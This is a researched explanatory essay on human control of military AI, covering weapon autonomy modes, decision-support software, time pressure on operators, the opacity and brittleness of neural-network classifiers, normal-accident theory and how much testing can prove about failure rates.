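# Human Control of Complex and Opaque Military AI

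## How are automated weapons operated and supervised?

Human control of military AI concerns what people still know, decide and can stop when machines carry out part of an attack. It covers both weapons that find and strike targets on their own and software that only recommends targets to a soldier or commander. Militaries had defences that could fire automatically long before the current wave of AI. Since 1980, the US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a Gatling gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft at close range (Michael Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The US Army fielded the Patriot air and missile defence system in January 1984, and the Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radar to its missiles, entered service in the same decade. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology cited an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences (*Automation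 in Military Operations*, 2022).

Most of these weapons have had a narrow range of targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warned of a trend towards looser limits on where militaries may use them and what they may target.

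### The functions of an attack

In an attack, people or machines must detect an object, track it, identify what it is and whose it is, decide whether to attack it, carry out the attack and assess the result. Militaries call this sequence the kill chain. Engineers can automate each step separately, so calling a weapon "automated" means little without specifying which steps the machine performs.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with US Army air defences for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how a Patriot unit divides tasks between crew and machine. Radar detects an object and software classifies it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew adds outside information and context, and judges whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement (the military's orders on when to use force) permit an attack. Depending on the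 mode, the crew or the computer then decides whether to fire. The missile steers itself to the target, and the crew can still abort it in flight.

Other weapons divide control between operator and machine differently. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before it dives on a target and explodes. Operators piloted earlier versions for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive, when the drone could keep pursuing the selected target even without a data link. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise objects by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an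 Overhaul* describes both cases and adds that in the war in Iran AI has automated or advised on steps before and after weapons are fired. The British Brimstone missile automates more of the process. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, its users can program it before launch to search a given area, where it identifies, tracks and strikes vehicles using its own sensor data.

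Dividing targeting into separate tasks has legal weight. States negotiate on autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a week of talks in which delegates argued over whether the description of such a weapon should include "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". If all three are required, a weapon falls outside the description when people identify its targets.

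### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in the decision to attack. With a person in the loop, the system attacks only if that person authorises it. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can stop it. Engineers also call this supervisory control. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

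The Patriot has a mode for each of the first two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the process. The radar, missiles and crew are the same in both modes, but a distracted or undecided operator will let a possible attacker through in semi-automatic mode and let the Patriot fire in automatic mode.

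A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic of the Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's crew had permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. That suited a nuclear exchange at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement in progress. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because a ballistic missile engagement was too complex and too fast for a person to direct step by step.

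Operators can also hand control to a weapon in the middle of a fight. A sailor normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. Horowitz treats the gun as an autonomous weapon that still involves human judgment, because a commander has authorised its use and an operator has decided when to switch modes.

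Weapons that nobody can call back have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could already detect, attack and destroy radar emitters. A more recent example is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly perceive, select and strike targets without an operator. Just Security attributes the claim that the V2U is autonomous to Ukrainian intelligence.

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous, which correspond roughly to having a human in, on or out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This category includes many guided missiles that no one can redirect after launch, so the operator is in the loop when choosing the target but may have no control afterwards.

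Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons in 2023, would drop phrases like "human in the loop". He argues that they suggest continuous supervision during combat, which even conventional weapons do not have, and he prefers to speak of the human judgment that authorises force before a weapon is released. This is a fair point about missiles, but a Patriot crew sits at a console through every shot, so the old phrases still mark a real difference there. A standard that covers only the moment of authorisation also leaves open whether anyone could stop a mistake afterwards.

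### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to the ICRC (2022), a person activates or launches the weapon, its sensors collect information from the surroundings, and it strikes when that information matches a generalised "target profile". The person may therefore know what type of object the weapon will hit but not which one.

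Under this definition, a weapon can be autonomous even while a person supervises it. A Patriot in automatic mode and a Phalanx both qualify, even when an operator is ready to intervene. People often mistakenly treat "autonomous" and "out of the loop" as synonyms.

It is harder to decide whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how its owners use it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which it says can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. The company has advertised them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision when an Altius finds a possible target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on the choice to let a machine act on its own.

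The CCW experts instead based their description on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' intentions or its primary function. Their chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained this in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He later told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Capability is the more practical test for deciding which weapons need rules, because a user can change a weapon's mode in seconds. But judging whether people controlled a particular strike requires knowing which mode they were using.

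A weapon also stays in the category when a person has told it what to look for. An earlier draft, the experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), stated that a system still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In den Bosch drew the boundary between a class of targets, within which the system determines what to attack, and a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined.

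That boundary can move during a mission. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that the commander who approved the attack selected those targets.

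A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. It does not fire weapons itself. The US military's Project Maven, for example, uses AI to analyse images and video, and the British Army used AI to help it understand its surroundings during an exercise in Estonia in 2021. Although a person makes the final decision, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology observes that unarmed software can play a key role in identifying targets and so raises many of the same ethical issues as an armed system. An officer who approves a recommendation without the time or information to check it has little real control over the decision.

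It may also become harder to separate weapons from AI advisers. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI programs plan, test and carry out actions in several steps alongside human staff. It is unclear where such programs would fit into the American categories, which centre on the weapon.

### Written rules and learned software

None of these categories refers to the kind of software the machine runs. In older systems, engineers wrote the rules by hand. One rule might classify a fast object on a steep downward path as a ballistic missile. With machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, and a training process adjusts the program's internal values until its outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting criteria. The quality of the output depends heavily on how accurate, complete and representative the examples are, and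 it may be impossible to work out fully how the software reached a given answer. Software is called opaque when people cannot trace its output to reasons they can follow.

British and American definitions of autonomy differ. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory describes an autonomous system as one that uses AI to determine its own course of action, and an automated system as one that performs set tasks within limits fixed by people. A Phalanx firing by itself is an autonomous weapon in American terms but probably only an automated one in British terms. Project Maven relies on AI but is not a weapon.

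Hand-written rules do not guarantee good behaviour. Studies before 1984, in which Hawley took part, indicated that the Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its algorithms were brittle, meaning they worked in expected conditions but could fail suddenly in unusual or ambiguous ones. A crew under attack cannot read every line of such a program, as an engineer in principle could.

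### Operability and oversight

People who argue about human control often conflate operability, which is whether people can make the weapon do its job, with oversight, which is whether they can notice and prevent a wrong action. A Phalanx that destroys every missile in a large attack has proved operable under severe conditions, but this is no evidence that the sailor at the controls could have stopped it from firing at a friendly helicopter.

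Automation often makes weapons easier to operate. In a saturation attack, an enemy sends more missiles than the defenders can handle one by one, so operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed. The US Department of Defense accepted this reasoning in its 2012 policy, which has since been replaced. That policy allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against saturation or time-critical attacks, but not to select humans as targets.

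Oversight requires the operator to have situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next), enough time and a working means of intervention. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill that a US Senate panel approved in 2026 would require supervision by operators, ways to intervene or terminate, a fallback to manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected targets. Most of these requirements concern equipment, which Hawley's experience suggests is the easier part. For about 20 years, US air defences had been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and officials would declare the requirement met when there was little more than a "warm body" at the console. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained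 crew is in practice a fully automated one.

Measures that improve oversight can make a weapon harder to use. After Patriot units mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force barred the units from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley judged that this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to request authorisation when a ballistic missile is approaching.

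How well a crew manages either task depends a good deal on how much it trusts the machine. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's actual reliability in a given situation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgement. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability.

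Excessive trust mainly harms oversight, and Hawley found it in the Army's insistence before 2003 that Patriot crews trust the system without question. Too little trust can harm operability if the crew restrains the system during a saturation attack, when it needs to operate freely. In a 2020 survey of Australian military personnel, 30 per cent said they would be unwilling to deploy alongside potentially lethal robots that decide how to use force within a set area without direct human oversight, but such general opinions are a poor guide to whether soldiers will trust a system too much or too little when they operate it. For Hawley, trust must come from experience and is always specific to a situation. A crew may have good reason to leave the Patriot in automatic mode during a Scud attack, but much less reason an hour later, when friendly aircraft are returning.

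## Are modern weapons too complex to operate without automation?

A common argument for automating weapons is that people can no longer keep up with them. Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, made an early and strong version of this argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He predicted that new weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and that they would make the battlefield too complex. The archive of the US Army War College's journal lists the essay in both Parameters (2001) and Parameters (2011). The 2001 issue is the original, since Aviation Week summarised the essay on 17 December 2001 in Mann's *Bush Sees Long Future For Autonomous Weapons*.

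According to Mann, Adams traced the loss of control to automated information systems in general. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, maintained that technology could equip fighters but never replace them. Adams answered that computers were still far from their theoretical limits. He expected weapons to find and analyse targets, help decide on the attack, choose the munitions and report the results. He wrote that the difference between a machine that helps with the decision and one that makes it was "a matter of programming". People would remain as supervisors in case of a malfunction. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) quotes Adams's conclusion that technology was taking militaries to a place they "may not want to go" but probably could not avoid.

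"Too complex" covers several problems. A missile can move too fast for people to react, threats can arrive in greater numbers than a crew can handle, and sensors can collect more data than a staff can read. Some machines, including many modern fighter aircraft, are unstable unless a computer constantly corrects them. Each problem is a reason to automate some task, but that task is not always the decision to attack.

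### Speed and numbers

A ship has little time to respond to a fast missile that flies close to the sea. If the ship's radar antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at a height of 3 metres, the curve of the Earth prevents the radar from detecting the missile until it is about 25 km away. The missile covers that distance in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

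The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose also that the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 km away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The interceptor needs almost 6 seconds to travel that far, so it must leave the ship that long before the missile comes within 5 km. If four missiles arrive together and the crew deals with them one after another, it has even less time for each.

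| Speed of attacking missile | Detection to impact | Time to identify it and launch | Time per missile if four arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 83 s | 61 s | 15 s |
| 900 m/s | 28 s | 17 s | 4 s |

These illustrative numbers are generous because they leave out the time a radar needs to establish a reliable track, and the time for a second shot if the first one misses. A person can press a button within 17 seconds but can hardly investigate anything. With a full minute, a trained crew might check for a civilian radio signal or ask another ship's crew what they see. The time available depends partly on where a military puts its sensors. If a distant aircraft or ship detects the fast missile at 100 km, the crew has 111 seconds before impact.

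Some attacks happen too fast for operators to be given more time to decide. In Iraq and Afghanistan the US military used C-RAM, which Singer describes as shooting down rockets and mortar rounds without a human command. Hawley criticizes how the Army used the Patriot, but he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary in a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. He calls a crew that keeps interfering "too closely on-the-loop".

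Militaries also have trouble controlling large numbers of their own machines. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* draws on models of air traffic control and drone piloting. It puts the limit for one person at 16 craft if the person only picks destinations, 7 for moderately complex piloting or tasks, and 4 for complex craft of different kinds. But Singer reports that operators performed 50 per cent worse on average when they controlled two drones instead of one. The difference may be due to how much of the work was automated, since software does the flying when an operator only picks destinations.

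We can't infer from this how many incoming missiles a crew can handle, which is a different task, or who should decide to fire. Under a US Army plan that Singer describes, two people would have supervised ten ground robots that moved largely by themselves but still needed permission to shoot.

### Data overload and unstable aircraft

Armies collect far more images, signals and reports than their staff can review. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI can find patterns in this material that people would miss, and that commanders will increasingly struggle to make well-informed decisions quickly enough. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control project is based on similar reasoning. *From Reliability to Fit* explains that such projects join previously separate systems and use AI to analyse the data quickly, so that staff can work from one continuously updated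 picture.

This is a good argument for decision-support systems, but it doesn't show that software should make the decision. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) criticises the emphasis on speed. The OODA loop is the American strategist John Boyd's model of how people in war observe, orient, decide and act, then begin again. In Johnson's reading, Boyd cared most about orientation, the step in which people use experience, culture and new information to make sense of what they have observed. Popular versions of the model instead suggest that whoever completes the loop faster wins. But getting more observations sooner does little to help a commander who has misunderstood the situation.

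Johnson also argues that AI cannot reliably do this interpretation, a claim that was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now. His more useful point is that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgements required are precise and fairly predictable. Those conditions nearly hold for tracking a ballistic missile, but not for working out why a convoy has stopped beside a hospital.

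The case for automation is strongest when a weapon is physically unstable. When a gust lifts the nose of a stable aircraft, the airflow over the tail pushes the nose back down. In an unstable aircraft, the disturbance grows. If it doubled every quarter of a second, to take a hypothetical rate, an error of one degree would reach 16 degrees within a second, before most pilots could do much to correct it. The designers of the American F-16 fighter gave up some natural stability to make the aircraft more agile. The F-16 is therefore "fly-by-wire", meaning that the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a flight computer, which moves the control surfaces and makes constant small corrections of its own that even a well-trained pilot could not make.

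Hardly anyone would say that an F-16 pilot has lost control over the use of force, even though the aircraft can't be flown without its computer. The computer works out how far to move the tail, while the pilot chooses where to fly and whether to shoot. Other machines that depend on automation can also leave those choices to a person.

### Do people make fast systems worse?

Adams expected people to fall behind. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, go further in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, arguing that people who take part in a system running at machine speed will damage it. The title refers to an episode of the American television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through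 and orders the belt to go faster.

In their essay, Hill and Gerras criticize the Pentagon's policy that AI may advise but a person is always responsible for the use of force. The policy's supporters reason that people and machines are good at different things, so the two together will outperform either alone. Hill and Gerras think this conclusion doesn't follow, because even if human judgement has something to add, a person may be unable to exercise it when there is no time to think.

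They expect performance to deteriorate in stages. More sensors, more autonomous machines and more complex networks increase the number and speed of decisions, until people become a bottleneck. Each delay makes later decisions more out of date, and drones and sensors that should work together lose coordination.

Under this pressure, some officers will approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, or accept the AI's advice without making the required checks. Others will change the settings without permission, for example by reducing the information on their screens or letting the AI handle more decisions automatically. These officers are still formally in the loop, but they have moved themselves on the loop or out of it. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI able to make lethal decisions without human intervention is probably inevitable.

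Hill and Gerras describe a believable mechanism and offer some testimony for it. An Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, software for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, said that the targets never ended and that another 36,000 were always waiting. But Hill and Gerras report no experiment comparing the same system with and without human approval. Lavender is also an awkward example for an argument about unavoidable speed, because an attacker bombing from a list has considerable control over the pace, while a crew under missile attack does not.

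It is also unclear whether removing people would improve matters. Even a hasty reviewer might catch a wrong recommendation that an automatic system would carry out. Hill and Gerras cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend on each other so closely that small faults spread. They worry that human improvisation makes such accidents more likely. Johnson also draws on Perrow but sees the danger in the AI, because its algorithms react faster and less predictably, leaving less time to recover. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that if several countries let computers retaliate automatically, a false alarm could turn into a full-scale war before anyone intervened.

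In one well-known case, a person improved the outcome in a fast system by rejecting its warning. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, received an alert in September 1983 that the United States had launched a handful of nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a first strike would involve far more missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the launch, and he knew that the new satellites and computers could make mistakes. He correctly declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. However, Petrov had minutes to decide and could compare the alert with a second source, and a sailor with 17 seconds may have neither advantage.

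### Which decisions have to be fast?

A ship's crew may need a computer to track a missile and guide an interceptor to it. But people can decide hours or days earlier which area to defend, what kinds of object to shoot at, how long the system should stay active and whether to undertake the mission.

The Aegis system already divides the work between people and a computer. Singer lists four modes, ranging from one in which people work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot, to a "casualty" mode in which the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. In "automatic special", an intermediate mode, people set the priorities, such as destroying bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to apply them.

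*Meaningful human command* (2023) turns this division of labour into a general proposal. It grants that if war keeps speeding up while human thought does not, people will lose real-time awareness of what their machines are doing. It suggests that people with the proper authority write directives in advance. They would consult experts and choose the system's future actions without time pressure, using the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call type 2 thinking.

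Such directives give commanders more control over which missions a weapon performs than over mistakes it makes during them. A commander can decide, after careful thought, that a battery may fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, but the battery could still fire at an aircraft if its software mistakes the aircraft for a missile. Advance planning also covers only the situations that the planners thought of.

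Militaries have fewer reasons to hurry when attacking than when defending. They can usually strike a fixed target such as a bridge later, although a mobile missile launcher may move. The pressure for speed in attack comes largely from rivalry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a spiral in which AI quickens the pace of war, the faster pace makes AI more necessary, and people eventually have to hand over decisions because they can no longer assess what is happening. This could well happen, but states would be creating the need for AI themselves and could in principle agree to limit it. Such an agreement could not give defenders more time to respond to a ballistic missile already in flight.

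The boundary between interception and attack is easier to define than to maintain. By 2009, some manufacturers had fitted robots with "counter-sniper" equipment that automatically located anyone who fired and pointed a laser beam at them. Singer quotes a US officer as saying that a machine that can hit someone with a laser range finder can also hit them with a bullet. The argument for speed is much the same as for C-RAM, since a sniper can escape in the seconds an operator takes to decide. But an armed robot that mistook a bystander for a sniper would kill a person, whereas C-RAM often just wastes ammunition when it fires at something that isn't a mortar round.

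Militaries also have a reason to automate that has little to do with complexity. An enemy who jams the radio link can disable any robot that needs permission to fire, so officers told Singer they wanted an exception to this requirement for machines cut off from their operators. Better training or a calmer pace would not solve that problem. But an army could program a drone to return home if it loses contact.

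### Automation and expertise

Military planners expected machines to displace people long before modern AI. Herr recounts that US Navy and Air Force planners in the 1960s believed radar and air-to-air missiles had made close combat between fighters obsolete. The services largely stopped teaching specialised air-combat tactics and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun.

In the first half of the Vietnam air war, the US Air Force and Navy both lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Air Force blamed its technology and spent its resources on better missiles and aircraft, while the Navy blamed its training and set up the TOPGUN school, where pilots practised realistic air combat. From 1970 to 1973 the Navy shot down more than 12 North Vietnamese aircraft for each one it lost, but the Air Force's ratio did not improve.

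The two services flew different missions with partly different equipment, so training may not account for the whole gap. The pilots still depended on radar and missiles, but planners had badly underestimated the skill needed to use them. Herr expected that in 2030 the human brain would still far outperform computers at the highest-level mental tasks. His evidence included chess tournaments in which people with fairly simple programs beat chess supercomputers. AI has advanced much faster than he expected, and the best chess programs no longer need human help, but the Vietnam case does not depend on people being cleverer than machines.

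People still hope that automation will reduce the demand for skill. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* recounts how attending four war games about future conflict persuaded its author, at the time, that electronic aids would let fewer and less-trained people do more tasks faster. Hawley considers this one of the most common myths about automation. Automated systems tend to have more components than the systems they replace. An operator may have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and people are poor at watching for long periods when nothing happens.

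The skills also become harder to learn and keep. Operators who step in only when the automation fails don't get the regular practice that comes from firing every missile by hand. Yet they have to understand the whole system, including how its algorithms produce its actions, and may have to use that knowledge without warning in a situation nobody has seen before. Hawley argues that simulators help less than one might expect, because the extreme situations in which human intervention is most needed are difficult to reproduce in training.

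After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army instead gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley wrote in 2017 that operators still did not stay in hands-on roles long enough to become truly proficient.

More complex warfare may also require more people in headquarters. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) proposes that future conditions will force militaries to bring significant human resources into command, although technology will change what those people do. This is a forecast, but drones give it some support. Herr notes that each drone mission relies on hundreds of people, from analysts to maintenance crews.

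The deep knowledge Hawley expects of operators is harder to acquire when a weapon runs on machine learning, because the crew has no written rules to study. As a result, even an expert crew may not know when the system is about to fail.

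## Why is the behaviour of AI software hard to predict?

When an older air-defence computer misidentified an aircraft, engineers could look for the rule that caused the error, but software that has learned from examples contains no such rule. Its developers know how they trained it and can measure how often it is right, yet they can't fully predict what it will do in a situation they haven't tested.

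### How a network turns pixels into a label

Suppose a developer wants software to sort aerial photographs of vehicles into tanks, trucks and buses. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is given to the program as 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The program is usually a neural network. It multiplies each number by a "weight", adds the results, and passes the sum on if it is greater than zero. It does this many times with different weights, then repeats the process on the sums. After several of these rounds, called layers, it produces one score each for tank, truck and bus.

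A standard formula converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 4.0 for tank, 2.5 for truck and 0.5 for bus become 80, 18 and 2 per cent, so the screen shows "tank, 80%". This figure only compares the three scores and is not the chance that the label is right. The software must also label a photograph of a tractor as a tank, a truck or a bus, and it may give that label 95 per cent.

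The weights start as random numbers. During training, the developer feeds in photographs that people have labelled, and the program computes a penalty for each answer, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's share. The penalty for the answer above is 0.22 if the vehicle really is a tank and 1.7 if it is a truck. The program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the penalty, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After millions of these adjustments, the program labels most of the photographs correctly.

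No one has told the program what a tank looks like. The developer can print out every weight, but a first layer that computes 1,000 sums from all the pixels alone has about 150 million, and none of them need represent a turret or a gun barrel. Repeating the calculation by hand would reproduce the label without giving a reason for it. The weights may also capture something the developer didn't intend. If nearly all the tanks in the training photographs stand on muddy tracks, weights that respond to mud can reduce the penalty as well as weights that respond to turrets.

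### Opacity, unpredictability and brittleness

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from two common demands on AI, that it should do what people expect and that it should do so for reasons they can understand. A system can meet one and fail the other.

The vehicle classifier would still be opaque if it were right 999 times in 1,000. If it were that accurate everywhere its owners used it, they could predict its performance very well without understanding how it works.

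A system is unpredictable when its users can't tell in advance what it will do, and this can happen even if its software isn't opaque. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of the Harpy drone in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Its users understand that it dives onto radars, but they may know only the general area where enemy radars are likely to be, so they can't say which one it will hit.

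Brittleness, or sudden failure in unusual conditions, also affects hand-written software such as the Patriot's rules for engaging aircraft. Scharre gives the example of an alarm clock set to "p.m." instead of "a.m.", which follows its instructions exactly but doesn't wake its owner in the morning.

These problems need different remedies. Shortening the Harpy's flight time would narrow its choice of targets, but explaining its software would not. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a report on transparency in military AI, notes that in international debates, "transparency" covers explainability, predictability and reliability, among other things. This grouping is unhelpful because a developer who adds an explanation tool can claim progress on transparency without making the weapon more reliable.

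### Where surprises come from

One common source of surprise is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those in which soldiers use it. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles in the open and 20 per cent of vehicles partly hidden under trees. If 5 per cent of the vehicles in the test photographs are under trees, the measured error rate is about 2 per cent. If the enemy then parks half its vehicles under trees, the rate rises to 10.5 per cent, even though the software has not changed.

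UNIDIR (2021) calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", because users can be sure they will happen but can't predict each one. Military software is especially prone to them because wars take place in new locations and against opponents who change their equipment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that militaries are using models that developers built for civilian purposes.

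An enemy can also search for inputs that produce the wrong label. In a simplified example, a network feeds all 150,528 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, straight into the tank score through weights with an average size of 0.002. Someone who knows the weights can shift each value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. A person would hardly notice the change, but the reductions add up to 150,528 × 0.002 × 0.01, or about 3. The tank score drops from 4.0 to 1.0, and if the truck score stays at 2.5, the label becomes "truck".

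Real networks have more layers. An enemy can also rarely alter every pixel in someone else's camera, so paint, netting and decoys are more practical. But the calculation shows how a pattern that wouldn't fool a person might still fool the software.

Programs that work well separately can fail in combination. One program might detect an object, another classify it, a third match it to a known unit and a fourth rank it as a target. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time. Information also gets lost between programs. The ranking program may receive the label "tank" without the classifier's 80 per cent confidence score, or without any sign that the photograph was blurred. Arnold and Toner warned in *AI Accidents* (2021) that an AI tool's unpredictable failure could cripple the larger system around it.

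Interactions with an opponent's machines are even harder to test. One country's patrol drone might switch on its targeting radar whenever an unknown aircraft comes close, while its rival's drone treats any targeting radar as the start of an attack. Both drones could pass every trial at home, because neither country can test its drone against the other's software. Scharre worries that an autonomous drone on patrol in a crisis could strike an otherwise legitimate target and start a fight that nobody had ordered.

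Developers also change software after testing it, perhaps to correct an error or make it recognise a new enemy vehicle. With hand-written code, an engineer can at least see which lines changed. Retraining can change millions of weights at once, and correcting a classifier's errors in snow may make it less accurate in sand. Trials of the old version are then weaker evidence about the new one, and it is hard to know how much weaker without repeating them.

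### Normal accidents

According to Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Hill and Gerras and Johnson apply to fast-moving warfare, accidents result more from the structure of a system than from any single bad part or careless operator. A fault in one part can disturb another that seems unrelated, and spread before anyone has time to contain it. Such accidents may be rare, but Perrow called them normal because they are bound to happen eventually.

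His classic example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

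All this took 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators couldn't tell which indicators to trust. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes, by which time they had made some wrong corrections. Scharre refuses to call this human error, because the operators acted on the best information they had. The case matters for supervised weapons because the operators at Three Mile Island had full authority to intervene but didn't know what to do for over two hours.

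Scharre applies the theory to weapons by considering how much damage a failing system can do before someone corrects it. He compares four weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking software, and imagines that the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones:

| Weapon | Time in the air | Consequence of the error |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile, fired at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target at most, after which the crew can stop firing |
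| Harpy, which searches a wide area | Over 2.5 hours | One wrong target per Harpy, but it may be impossible to recall those in the air |
| Drone that needs approval for each target | Hours | Operators can refuse a wrong target, or stop after the first mistake |
| Drone that needs no approval | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The comparison holds even if the drone that needs no approval makes fewer errors than a person would, because its rare failures can be much larger.

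Normal accident theory is less useful for deciding whether a particular weapon is safe enough, because it doesn't provide a failure rate. A weapon that fails once in 10,000 uses on average has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses, while one that fails once in a million has a 1 per cent chance. An accident is inevitable in the long run with either weapon, but a military could reasonably accept the second risk and reject the first.

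Some organisations also have far fewer accidents than the theory might suggest. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a rival school of scholars who study these "high-reliability organisations", including the crews of US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. They attribute the low accident rates to a culture of deferring to expertise and learning from failures, and to a structure that lets authority move up or down as needed. They have proposed the same model for autonomous weapons.

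The carriers are good evidence that an organisation can run complex systems without frequent disasters. But a crew can apply what it learns from a failure only if the machine stays much the same, and developers may retrain AI software every few weeks. *Machine Failing* argues that both theories are too narrow for military systems that rely heavily on software, and also traces accidents to the way militaries buy and develop that software.

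### What testing can prove

A military that can't read the rules can still count failures. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

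(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes a series of trials without failing, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is therefore 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs.

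At ten live flights a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. Simulation is far quicker, but testers then have to show that the simulated trees, smoke and camera faults are realistic enough. That still requires live trials, but fewer.

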